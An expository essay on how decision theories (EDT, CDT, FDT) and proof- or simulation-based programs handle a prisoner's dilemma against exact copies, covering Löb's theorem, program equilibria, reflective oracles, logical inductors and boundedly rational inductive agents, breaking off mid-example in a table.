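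The forum essay *A case for cooperation* disputes the independence assumption. It argues that the prisoners' separate cells prevent them from influencing each other, but their choices may still be correlated, as almost everything is. This is true, but a slight correlation is not enough to justify cooperation. In the game used here, even an EDT agent cooperates only if the probability that the moves match is above 3/4.

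Whether a game between exact copies counts as a prisoner's dilemma is partly a matter of definition. The payoff table is the same, and each run still ranks outcomes only by its own payoff. If Binmore is right that the game has one player, that player chooses a single move for both runs, which is step 3 of the argument. His objections therefore limit the argument to exact or near copies but don't refute it in those cases.

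He finds a similar confusion in Newcomb's problem. In his version, one box contains a dollar and the other contains either two dollars or nothing, so the prizes are in the same proportion as 1/3 and 2/3. He argues that no game can meet three conditions at once: Alice moves after Bob, Bob knows what she will choose, and she has more than one choice. If Alice moves first, Bob can respond to her choice, but that violates the first condition. If Bob moves first, he cannot know what she will do unless she has only one choice. A compatibilist would deny that the conditions conflict. Bob may know what Alice will choose because he knows how she will reason, and her reasoning still determines the choice.

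Binmore also applies his objection to voting. Suppose that 10,000 people think and feel as you do. Binmore argues that you shouldn't count their votes along with your own when deciding whether to vote, since they won't stay at home just because you do. Counting them would make voting seem more worthwhile, because an election is far more likely to be decided by 10,000 votes than by one. He has a good case here, since these people are not copies of you, and people who share your opinions may decide whether to vote in quite different ways.

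### Why cooperators end up richer

Programs that cooperate earn 2/3 against their exact copies, and programs that defect earn 1/3. In debates about Newcomb's problem, one-boxers make the corresponding point by asking two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

Causal decision theorists usually answer that one-boxers are offered better choices. A one-boxer typically chooses between a million and a million plus a thousand and takes the smaller sum, while a two-boxer typically chooses between nothing and a thousand and takes the larger. Against an exact copy, a cooperator faces another cooperator and gets 2/3 when, on the causal view, it could have had 1, while a defector faces another defector and gets 1/3 rather than nothing. On this view, the defector chooses the better of two poor options, and the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality.

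Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, rejects the claim that the predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. If causal theorists judge an act by what it causes, Greene argues, they should accept that rational agents sometimes end up worse off. The complaint that irrationality is being rewarded is even harder to make about copies, because there is no predictor and the payoffs are those of an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

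Greene suggests treating the dispute as one about how to set up an experiment. An experimenter can measure the effect of an *act* by holding the prediction fixed and varying the act, in which case two-boxing brings $1,000 more. The experimenter can instead measure the effect of a *decision theory* by giving different theories to different agents and letting the predictor respond. Agents whose theory recommends one-boxing then tend to get the million.

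When the players are copies, the first experiment is the one described earlier, in which a coin toss overwrites one run's move and defecting earns 1/3 more. The second puts a theory into the program that both runs share, so the theory that recommends cooperating earns 1/3 more. Greene thinks the second experiment is the right test of rationality. He considers the most rational agents to be the ones that do best among agents with the same goals and abilities, accurate beliefs and equal luck. He argues that it would be odd for rationality to be a handicap.

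He does not conclude that EDT is correct. In a transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the player can see what is in both boxes before choosing. CDT and EDT agents both take everything, so the predictor usually leaves the million out. Agents who would leave the thousand behind even when they can see the million tend to get rich.

A causal theorist can accept the results of both experiments. A programmer whose program will meet its exact copy should make it cooperate, since writing the program causes both moves. But the causal theorist holds that a program can be worth writing even if it doesn't choose rationally each time it runs. To answer this objection, Greene must also claim that we should judge whole ways of deciding rather than single acts, which the payoffs alone cannot establish.

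Carlsmith makes the case for one-boxing more vivid by imagining practice rounds with toy money, an idea he takes from Gary Drescher. A player practicing against its exact copy would find that cooperating always brought 2/3 and defecting always brought 1/3, whatever tricks it tried. After enough rounds, it would expect the same with real money. The example works best for exact copies. Players who are merely similar might choose differently in the practice rounds even if they would choose alike for real money, which is the case that matters.

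Agents can also get the payoffs of mutual cooperation without a new decision theory. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests building CDT agents that care about each other. If each copy values the other's payoff as much as its own, then when the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 4/3 and defecting is worth 1. When the other defects, cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 2/3. Cooperating therefore dominates defecting. The player need only value the other's payoff at more than half its own, because cooperating lowers its own payoff by 1/3 and raises the other's by 2/3. Schwarz thinks agents like this would do well in a world like ours. That may help to explain how cooperation evolved, but it doesn't settle what two selfish copies should do.

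### When an agent already knows its inclinations

EDT agents cooperate because their move is evidence of what the copy will do. The *tickle defence* is the argument that an agent's move is often weaker evidence than it seems. Philosophers developed it to defend EDT in cases like the smoking lesion, but in a prisoner's dilemma it can remove an EDT agent's reason to cooperate.

Suppose you wake up with all your clocks broken and wonder whether to run to work. People who run to work are often late, but many of them run because they know they are late. You don't know the time, and you know why you are thinking of running, so your running is no further evidence that you are late. The smoking lesion may work in the same way. If the lesion leads people to smoke only by giving them a desire to smoke, then noticing the desire (the "tickle") already gives you the evidence that you have the lesion,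 and smoking adds no more.

In the earlier example, a similar upbringing gave both players the same inclination, either to cooperate or to defect. Suppose the two inclinations are equally likely and each player independently follows the shared one with probability 0.95. An EDT agent that has not yet noticed its own inclination expects the moves to match with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, which is high enough for it to cooperate.

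If it notices that it is inclined to cooperate, it expects the other player to cooperate with probability 0.95 whichever move it makes, so defecting is worth 0.97 and cooperating 0.63. If it notices an inclination to defect instead, defecting is worth 0.37 and cooperating 0.03. It defects in both cases, because it has already learned everything about the other player that it could have learned from its own move.

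The tickle defence does not remove the correlation between exact copies. If the player notices an inclination to cooperate, so does the copy, and if the player then has second thoughts and defects, so does the copy. As long as the player still considers both moves possible, the probability that the copy cooperates is 1 if the player cooperates and 0 if it defects, whatever the player has already noticed about itself. The defence removes the correlation only if everything else that determines whether a player acts on its inclination varies independently between the players. Nothing varies independently between exact copies, though separate random numbers would if the players had them.

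The remaining danger is that the player learns so much about itself that it becomes certain of its move before choosing. To evaluate the other move, it would then have to assume something it considers impossible. Abram Demski, who helped develop the BRIA theory, has examined how far EDT and CDT agree when an EDT agent takes into account everything it knows about itself. Some people may be content for EDT agents to defect even against deterministic twins, but Carlsmith is not, because cooperation in such cases is a large part of what attracts him to EDT.

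The defence also has limits as a defence of EDT. It assumes that agents can observe whatever is influencing their decisions, and an agent that doesn't know its own preferences may still treat smoking as bad news. It also doesn't help with the blackmail case that Yudkowsky and Soares press against EDT. Termites would cost you a million dollars. An accurate predictor sends you a letter asking for $1,000 if either you have termites or you will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. Once you have the letter, paying means that you almost certainly have no termites, so an EDT agent pays, however well it knows itself. But paying doesn't prevent termites. An agent that is disposed to pay gets termites just as often as one that isn't, and it receives more letters. Anyone who defends cooperation on EDT's grounds has to explain why evidence should guide the choice against a copy but not the choice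 about the letter.

### Objections to functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) tells agents to cooperate with their copies. Schwarz calls its recommendations "insane", both in the twins' dilemma and in other cases. Suppose that you can keep a ruinous secret by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once. An FDT agent refuses, because blackmailers rarely target agents whom they expect to refuse. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer avoid it. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

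William MacAskill defends a general principle that supports Schwarz's judgement. Under this principle, *Guaranteed Payoffs*, an agent who is certain of every option's payoff should choose the option with the highest. An FDT agent violates it when it refuses to pay the blackmailer, or when it leaves a visible thousand dollars behind in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Carlsmith thinks such violations can be reasonable, because an agent may do well to follow the policy it would have committed itself to beforehand. He also sees a link with the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, where two-boxers argue that you would take both boxes if you could see inside, so you should take both now.

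The corresponding argument is harder to make when the other player is an exact copy. Suppose a player is told that its copy has cooperated. If the copy was not told the same about the player, the two have different inputs and are no longer exact copies. If both were told this and it is true, then both must cooperate, so neither can defect in response. A player can therefore accept Guaranteed Payoffs and still cooperate with its exact copy.

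Schwarz also doubts that FDT agents do better, because an environment could contain someone who punishes agents for using FDT. Greene had already proposed excluding such cases by requiring that a fair test reward or punish agents only for what they do or what someone predicts they will do, and not for which theory they use. The game against an exact copy meets this requirement, since the payoffs depend only on the two moves.

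Another of Schwarz's cases is harder to dismiss. You are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make you miserable. You have reason to think that your father faced the same choice and used FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, you would probably not exist. You would rather exist, even miserably, so FDT recommends having children. A CDT agent in your place would not have children and would be better off.

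Schwarz's comparison assumes that you exist and that you follow a different decision theory from your father's. If you and your father had to share a theory, most CDT agents like you would never have been born. Two exact copies do have to share one, so the case need not count against cooperating with a copy, though it does count against any claim that FDT agents always do better.

Schwarz's more technical objections concern the impossible suppositions that FDT requires. He knows of no good method for working out what follows from them. He also asks whether the agent may hold fixed what FDT outputs in other problems. If it may not, it might choose an act in this problem because of the act's advantages in others.

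Schwarz suggests a simpler supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act in this problem", which could be true because agents of both kinds exist. It also seems to be enough against an exact copy. My copy is the same kind of agent as I am, so we each earn 2/3 if we are the kind who cooperates here and 1/3 if we are the kind who defects. The case for cooperating with an exact copy therefore does not depend on FDT's treatment of impossible suppositions, though Schwarz himself does not draw this conclusion.

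MacAskill objects that it may be unclear whether two physical processes run the same function. For example, a foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and omit it wherever ours shows one. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means "negative" there too, but the same function in different notations if people there use it to mark positive numbers. The machinery alone does not determine which description is correct, yet an FDT agent's choice could depend on it.

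This objection matters little for exact copies. They share their code and input, so any way of interpreting one run's output as the result of a function applies equally to the other's. The objection is more serious for reasoners that are only similar. A defender of FDT could say that the label "same function" is unimportant as long as the agent knows how the two outputs correspond, as anyone who knows both calculators' notations does. But the agent would still need to know how far another person's reasoning depends on the same function as its own, and Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how it could learn this.

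### What philosophers choose in Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have not settled whether to take one box or both in Newcomb's problem. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 31 percent favoured taking both boxes, 21 percent favoured taking one, and 47 percent gave some other answer. In the 2020 survey, 39.0 percent chose both boxes and 31.2 percent chose one.

The surveys do not show how many two-boxers would defect against an exact copy. Lewis thought that Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma should receive the same answer. But Nozick defended taking one box if the predictor is infallible and both boxes if it is only very reliable. Someone who applied his distinction to the prisoner's dilemma would cooperate with an exact copy and defect against a copy whose choice matched theirs 99 times out of 100.

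## Avoiding contradiction when an agent reasons about itself

An agent that can work out its own program's output has trouble reasoning from "if I cooperate, my copy will cooperate". Suppose it has deduced that it will defect. In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so both "if I cooperate, my copy will cooperate" and "if I cooperate, my copy will defect" are true. Switching to probabilities doesn't help, because the agent then has the same problem as the EDT agent: it must condition on a move it gives probability zero.

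The standard theory of rational choice assumes *logical omniscience*, meaning that an agent knows every logical and mathematical truth, including what its own program will output. Oesterheld and colleagues object that no real agent can know all this. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain 0.6 and the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under the standard theory, it should work out the digit and take the better option. A real agent can't do the calculation, and the theory doesn't specify what it should do instead, although 0.6 is clearly the sensible choice if the digit is as unpredictable as a coin toss. They also object that logical omniscience can lead to contradictions when an agent's environment contains a description of the agent, as it does when the other player is a copy.

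Arbital lists two partial methods for supposing that a program has a certain output. An agent can add the output as a premise and derive what follows, though this sometimes gives strange results. It can also set the output in a causal graph, as an FDT agent does. This works for an exact copy if someone supplies the graph, but such graphs may be unable to represent anything more complicated than one algorithm running in two places. It is harder to design an agent that can find out for itself what its actions will lead to.

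### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the contradiction with a problem they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. An agent chooses between two options:

- *a*₀ pays 1/2 for certain.
- *a*₁ pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this problem, chooses *a*₀, and pays 0 otherwise.

Suppose the agent is deterministic and logically omniscient, and always takes whichever of its two options it knows to be worth more. Its program must choose one of them.

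1. If the program chooses *a*₀, the agent knows this, so it knows that *a*₁ is worth 1. Since 1 is more than 1/2, it takes *a*₁, which contradicts the assumption.
2. If the program chooses *a*₁, the agent knows that *a*₁ is worth 0. Since 1/2 is more than 0, it takes *a*₀, which is again a contradiction.

So no such agent can exist. A program can always take *a*₀ and earn 1/2, but it doesn't take the option with the higher value, because *a*₁ is worth 1 whenever the program chooses *a*₀.

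The contradiction depends on valuing *a*₁ while holding fixed that the program chooses *a*₀. An agent that asked what it would get *if it chose a*₁ would answer 0 and take the certain 1/2. But this kind of "if" causes problems once an agent knows its own output.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, find a similar contradiction in an ordinary game, Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. One wins a dollar if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs and each predicts the other perfectly, no pair of choices is possible, because the loser would have switched.

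A CDT agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against its exact copy does not face this contradiction. It can know that it and its copy will both defect and still consider defecting the better move. An agent that wants to cooperate *because* its copy will do the same has to compare cooperating with defecting, even though it already knows that it won't do one of them.

### Spurious proofs

An agent doesn't have to be logically omniscient to be misled by facts about itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*", and then takes whichever bill the proven statement favours. It should take the $10, but it may instead prove this statement, called *P*:

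*If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0.*

The proof uses *Löb's theorem*, a result about formal systems that are strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. One might expect such a system to be able to prove, for any statement, "if this statement is provable, it is true". Löb's theorem implies that it can do so only for statements that it can prove anyway. So if the system proves "if *P* is provable, *P* is true", it also proves *P*. For the agent with the two bills, the argument runs as follows:

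1. Suppose that *P* is provable and the agent finds the proof. It takes the $5, because *P* promises $5 for that and nothing for the $10.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of *P* is true.
3. It does not take the $10, so the second half of *P* is true as well, since its "if" part is false.
4. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The agent's proof system can follow this reasoning too.
5. By Löb's theorem, *P* is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

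*Issue with the 5 10 problem* questions the first step, because a proof may exist without the agent's particular search finding it. This is a fair point, since the agent would take the $10 if its search found a proof of the correct statement first. But searching short proofs first doesn't protect the agent. According to *Embedded Agency*, spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict. Uncertainty doesn't reliably prevent the mistake either, because an agent that is 95 percent sure it faces this choice can still make it within that 95 percent.

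*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* uses a simple example to show that a proof that an agent will do something is not a good reason for the agent to do it. The agent in the example kills itself if it can prove that it will, and otherwise drinks coffee. By Löb's theorem, it can prove that it will kill itself, so it does.

The same thing can happen against an exact copy. Let *P* now be "if I defect, I earn 1/3, and if I cooperate, I earn 0". If the agent finds a proof of *P*, it defects, and so does its copy. The first half of *P* is then true because the agent earns 1/3, and the second half is true because the agent doesn't cooperate. So *P* is true if it is provable, and Löb's theorem implies that it is provable. The agent defects if it finds that proof first. It may also be able to prove "if I cooperate, my copy cooperates", since they have the same program. This is consistent with *P*,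 because the two together imply only that the agent will not cooperate. So knowing that the moves must match is not enough to make this agent cooperate.

### Programs that read each other's code

One way to avoid these problems is to stop asking the agent to weigh its own possible moves. Suppose two people each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma for them, and each program can read the other's source code before it moves. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs in which neither person could gain by submitting a different program.

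Howard and the economist Preston McAfee each found a cooperative program equilibrium in the 1980s. Their program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both people submit it, each gets 2/3. If one of them switches to a different program, the other's program defects, and the person who switched gets at most 1/3. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot. One extra space in an otherwise identical opponent's code is enough to make both programs defect.

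In the 2026 AXRP interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld describes a more robust program that cooperates if it finds a proof that "if this program cooperates, the other program cooperates". The proof is easy when the opponent is an exact copy, because the two halves of the statement are then equivalent. An extra space in one program's code doesn't prevent the proof, because it doesn't change what the code does.

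Suppose the program's opponent always defects. If the program could prove that it would defect too, it could also prove the required statement, because the "if" part would be false. But finding that proof would make it cooperate, so it would have proved something false. If the proof system proves only truths, no such proof exists. The program therefore defects, but it cannot prove in advance that it will, so a false "if" cannot lead it to cooperate.

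Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Vladimir Slepnev showed that two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. If each instead ran the other to see what it did, neither would finish. Let *A* be the statement that the first copy cooperates and *B* the statement that the second does.

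1. If *A* is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so *B* is true. In the same way, if *B* is provable, *A* is true.
2. A proof of "*A* and *B*" would contain a proof of each.
3. So if "*A* and *B*" is provable, "*A* and *B*" is true. The proof system can establish this from the two programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, "*A* and *B*" is provable. Both programs find the proofs they need, and both cooperate.

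The argument works even if the two programs have different code or are written in different programming languages. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, provided that its proof system proves only true statements. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) restates the argument to show that a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium, because a player who switched to a program that defects against FairBot would earn 1/3 instead of 2/3.

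A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources. Two FairBots that check only proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ.

Löb's theorem leads to cooperation here and to a bad choice in the case of the two bills. The outcome depends on which proof a program acts on. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes CUPOD, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. With a limit of ten characters per proof, CUPOD cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short. With a high enough limit, two copies of CUPOD prove each other's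 defection and defect, even though CUPOD sounds more generous than FairBot. This follows from the argument that two copies of FairBot cooperate, because, as Oesterheld points out, that argument still works if we swap the labels "cooperate" and "defect".

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could earn 1 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This check needs a slightly stronger proof system. To prove that FairBot defects against a program that always defects, PrudentBot must rule out that FairBot finds a false proof of cooperation. Ordinary arithmetic can't rule this out because it can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot takes that consistency as an extra axiom.

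Oesterheld thinks it would be more natural to check whether the opponent would still cooperate if one's own program defected. But a program that is going to cooperate would then have to reason from the false assumption that it defects. PrudentBot avoids this by checking how the opponent plays against a different program.

### Simulations that stop at random

Programs can also cooperate without proving anything. Oesterheld's ϵGroundedFairBot cooperates outright with a small probability ϵ. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program on its own code and copies the resulting move. When it plays its copy, each simulation usually starts another, but eventually one cooperates outright. Each program waiting on a simulation then copies that move, so both players cooperate. The average number of nested simulations is (1 − ϵ)/ϵ, or 99 for ϵ = 0.01.

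With the payoffs used here, two such programs are in equilibrium if ϵ is below 1/2. An opponent that always defects gets 1 with probability ϵ and 1/3 otherwise, or 1/3 + 2ϵ/3 on average, which is less than the 2/3 from cooperating. For ϵ = 0.01, the defector averages 0.34.

The table shows how all these programs play, assuming that they search far enough to find the proofs they need.

| Program | Against its exact copy | Against its copy with an extra space | Against a constant defector | Against a constant cooperator |
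|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| CUPOD | Defects | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
| ϵGroundedFairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects with probability 1 − ϵ | Cooperates |

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that programs based on proofs can cooperate with programs based on simulation. One example pairs the program that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, the other cooperates" with ϵGroundedFairBot. The statement is easy to prove, because ϵGroundedFairBot either cooperates outright or copies its opponent's action. The first program therefore cooperates, and so does ϵGroundedFairBot.

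In the 2026 interview, Oesterheld also describes later work with Emery Cooper and Vincent Conitzer. If a program starts two or more simulations each time it runs, perhaps because it has several opponents, the nested simulations can multiply faster than they stop. The three researchers solve this by passing the same list of random numbers to every simulation, so that all of them stop at the same depth.

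If the players also share one list of random numbers, these programs can sustain any outcome in which each player gets more than the others could limit it to by punishing it. If each player has a private list, the results are more complicated and less favourable. With three players, for example, one can defect so rarely that the other two are unlikely to both detect it, and they may then fail to coordinate the punishment. This problem doesn't arise for two copies of ϵGroundedFairBot, which cooperate even with separate random numbers.

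These results show that copies can cooperate in a single round. But Oesterheld notes that CliqueBot simply follows its code rather than maximizing expected payoff, so a causal theorist can still say that CliqueBot is worth submitting even though it doesn't choose rationally. The approach also doesn't single out cooperation, since two programs that always defect are in equilibrium too. And the programs need access to each other's code, or at least the ability to run it. Oesterheld expects that players will often know much less, perhaps only a measure of how similar they are. He also doubts that anyone could prove much about the programs people use in practice.

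### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues keep the agent that compares its own moves, but give it a *reflective oracle* for predicting programs like itself. The oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than *p*?" It must answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the probability equals *p*. The programs in these questions may consult the oracle too.

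Letting the oracle answer randomly removes the contradiction. A program might ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and at that probability the oracle is allowed to give either answer. The same solution works for the Simplified Adversarial Offer if a separate run of the agent's program determines what *a*₁ pays. An agent that chooses each option with probability 1/2 then expects 1/2 from either one, so it has no reason to change its choice.

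Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build CDT agents. To choose between two moves, an agent asks the oracle whether a program outputs 1 with probability above or below 1/2. The program is written so that this probability is (*g* + 1)/2, where *g* is the agent's expected payoff from the first move minus its expected payoff from the second. The agent makes the first move if the oracle answers "above" and the second if it answers "below". Against a copy, cooperating earns 1/3 less than defecting, whatever the copy's probability of cooperating. With cooperating as the first move, *g* is therefore −1/3 and the program outputs 1 with probability 1/3, so the oracle must answer "below" and both copies defect.

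Fallenstein and colleagues prove in general that CDT agents with a reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium, and that a suitable oracle exists for every Nash equilibrium of the game. The oracle lets copies reason about each other without contradiction, but in the prisoner's dilemma they still earn only 1/3, because they follow CDT and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Daniel Filan, interviewing Oesterheld, notes that a program that runs its opponent and copies its move could work with a reflective oracle, depending on the oracle. For two copies of that program, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent, so which one occurs would depend on the oracle.

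Reflective oracles are also hard to obtain. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) explains that some are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can keep revising its answers until they settle on the right ones. But we may never be able to tell when an answer has settled. The theory also assumes that all players use the same oracle, which is hard to justify, according to the paper.

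### Logical inductors

A *logical inductor* assigns probabilities to logical statements and improves them over time, without having to know all the statements' consequences. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) compares these probabilities to prices in a stock market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 50 percent corresponds to a price of 50 cents. Roughly, the prices form a logical inductor if no trader with limited computing time and limited possible losses can make unlimited profits from them.

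*Logical Induction* (2016) gives an algorithm that meets this standard. It can assign probabilities to the outputs of long computations, and it learns accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities without running into the usual paradoxes. An agent can therefore remain uncertain about its own move while it deliberates. It seems natural to let the agent estimate its payoff conditional on each move and choose the move with the higher estimate, as an EDT agent would.

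Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, explains why this doesn't work reliably. One obstacle is that the agent never sees what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose it repeatedly chooses between $5 and $10, and one trader has most of the money in the market. The trader bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. The agent believes this and takes the $5. The bet is then void, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet in the next round. The agent may go on taking the $5 forever. As with the spurious proof, the agent's belief about the $10 leads it to take the $5, so the belief is never tested.

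A commenter replied that a logical inductor could get this particular choice right if its probabilities respected the rules of logic and it gave probability 1 to everything already proven. But the aim is to handle cases where the agent can't prove what each action will lead to and has to learn it from experience.

The obvious remedy is exploration. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes any action to which it had given a probability below ϵ. It then learns the payoff from taking the $10 and takes it nearly every time. But in a prisoner's dilemma, exploration can leave both players worse off. Suppose the opponent is about as powerful as the agent and tries to imitate it by predicting its moves. Both begin by cooperating. When the agent defects in order to explore, the opponent hasn't predicted this and still cooperates, so the agent earns 1 instead of 2/3. The agent learns to defect, the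 opponent learns to predict this, and both end up with 1/3.

An exact copy would explore at the same moments as the agent. If both usually defected, a round in which they explored by cooperating would earn each of them 2/3 instead of 1/3, which would teach them to cooperate. But if each used its own random numbers to decide when to explore, the copy would usually not be exploring when the agent was, and the agent would learn that defecting earns more.

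Garrabrant shows the same problem in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor shares the agent's beliefs. The agent gets a little more for taking the $10, but far more for being expected to take the $5. On a scale where the highest possible payoff is close to 0.1, an agent that always takes the $5, and is expected to, earns 0.105, while one that always takes the $10 earns 0.01. The agent still learns to take the $10, because its occasional experiments don't change what the predictor expects.

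The other obstacle concerns updatelessness, or choosing a whole rule instead of a single act. Suppose the agent knows whether a bit is 0 or 1, but a powerful predictor doesn't. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward if the predictor expects it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. The best rule is to take the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1. But an agent that knows the bit is 0 gains nothing from the predictor's expectation, and one that knows it is 1 can't affect what it would have done if the bit were 0, so the agent takes the $10 in both cases.

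An ordinary Bayesian agent could solve this by going back to the probabilities it held before it learned the bit. Garrabrant says that nobody knows how to do the same with a logical inductor, whose beliefs don't come from a fixed starting point in this way. This problem doesn't affect exact copies, which receive the same input, but it could affect two runs if one is told it is player 1 and the other is told it is player 2.

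We still need a computable agent that can learn to cooperate with its copy without proving anything about the copy's program. The agent must also learn without a defined reward for the move it didn't make, since any value given to that move may rest on a false assumption or an untested bet. Oesterheld and colleagues leave such rewards undefined and require the agent to test promising recommendations by following them. This is how a boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the guaranteed reward of 1/2 in the Simplified Adversarial Offer.

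## Building a boundedly rational inductive agent

The theory of boundedly rational inductive agents (BRIAs) describes how an agent should learn from many decisions, not how it should make any particular one. Oesterheld and colleagues state a criterion that a rational learner must meet and give an algorithm that meets it. The agent considers rules that each recommend an option and predict its reward. To check a prediction, the agent has to take the recommended option.

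### The setting

In each round the agent faces a *decision problem*, which is a finite set of options. It chooses one, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and moves on to the next problem, which may be completely different. The reward can depend on anything, including the output of the agent's own program, and later problems can depend on the agent's earlier choices.

In another interview with Filan, Oesterheld compares this to someone putting five boxes on your table every day, each with a description. You pick a box and get its reward, but you never learn what another box would have given you.

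The theory doesn't assume that there is a fact about what reward the agent would have got from the boxes it didn't choose. By contrast, in most work on *multi-armed bandits*, a standard model of trial-and-error learning named after slot machines, every option has a reward in each round whether or not the learner picks it.

The agent is also myopic. If the blue box gives a high reward today but lowers its rewards for the next 1,000 days, the agent should still take the box. This is a severe restriction for most purposes, but it suits a one-shot game, which has no later rewards.

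### The criterion

In each round, the agent makes a choice and *estimates* the reward it will get. A *hypothesis* also produces a choice and an estimate, called its *recommendation* and its *promise*. Any procedure that produces both can be a hypothesis, including a short program or a neural network. A hypothesis can specialize by promising 0 except on the problems it is good at. A BRIA is rational only relative to a given class of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a certain time limit.

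Write *eₜ* for the agent's estimate in round *t*, *rₜ* for its reward, and *hₜ* for a hypothesis's promise. The agent's *cumulative overestimation* after *T* rounds is

(*e*₁ − *r*₁) + (*e*₂ − *r*₂) + … + (*e* − *r* in round *T*).

The first half of the criterion is that the agent *does not overestimate*, meaning that its cumulative overestimation divided by *T* is at most 0 in the limit. The agent may still overestimate in some rounds, and the total excess may even grow, as long as the average excess goes to 0.

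The second half, *coverage*, governs how the agent treats hypotheses that promise more than the agent expects. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis in a round if *hₜ* is greater than *eₜ*. It *tests* a hypothesis by taking the option the hypothesis recommends, and a *test set* is a set of rounds in which it did so. The hypothesis's *record* is the sum of *rₜ* − *hₜ* over the rounds in the test set so far. If a hypothesis promises 0.7 in each of three tests and the rewards are 1, 0 and 0.5, its record is 1.5 − 2.1 = −0.6.

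An agent *covers* a hypothesis if one of two things is true:

- it rejects the hypothesis in only finitely many rounds, or
- the hypothesis's record, read off in the rounds where the agent rejects it, tends to minus infinity.

A BRIA for a class of hypotheses is an agent that does not overestimate and covers every hypothesis in the class.

If a hypothesis loses 50 points in early tests and the rewards then match its promises exactly, its record stays at −50, but the second condition still doesn't allow the agent to reject it forever. However, the agent never has to test a hypothesis that promises no more than the agent already expects.

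Avoiding overestimation and covering every hypothesis are not enough individually. Suppose that every round offers a choice between a sure 1/3 and a sure 2/3. An agent that always takes 1/3 and estimates 1/3 never overestimates, but it earns half of what it could. An agent that always takes 1/3 and estimates 1 covers every hypothesis, because no promise can exceed 1 and so it never rejects any, but it also earns only 1/3 per round.

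Suppose the agent must meet both requirements. The hypothesis that recommends the 2/3 and promises 2/3 has a record of 0 on every possible test set, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least 2/3. Since the agent does not overestimate, its rewards must also average at least 2/3 in the limit, which requires taking the 2/3 in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

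### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues build a BRIA by giving each hypothesis an account of virtual money, which starts at zero, and holding an auction in every round:

1. Each hypothesis bids its promise, or its entire wealth if that is less.
2. The highest bid wins. The agent takes the option that the winner recommends and adopts the winning bid as its own estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
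4. Every hypothesis, winner or not, receives a small allowance.

Hypotheses that promise too much lose money when they win, and then they can no longer bid high. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, hypothesis *i* receives an allowance of 1/(*n* *i*²) in round *n*.

Take the choice between 1/3 and 2/3 again, with only two hypotheses. The first overpromises: it recommends the 1/3 and promises 1. The second is accurate: it recommends the 2/3 and promises 2/3. If the overpromising hypothesis wins the tie in round 1, the auction begins like this:

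| Round | Overpromising hypothesis bids | Accurate hypothesis bids | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
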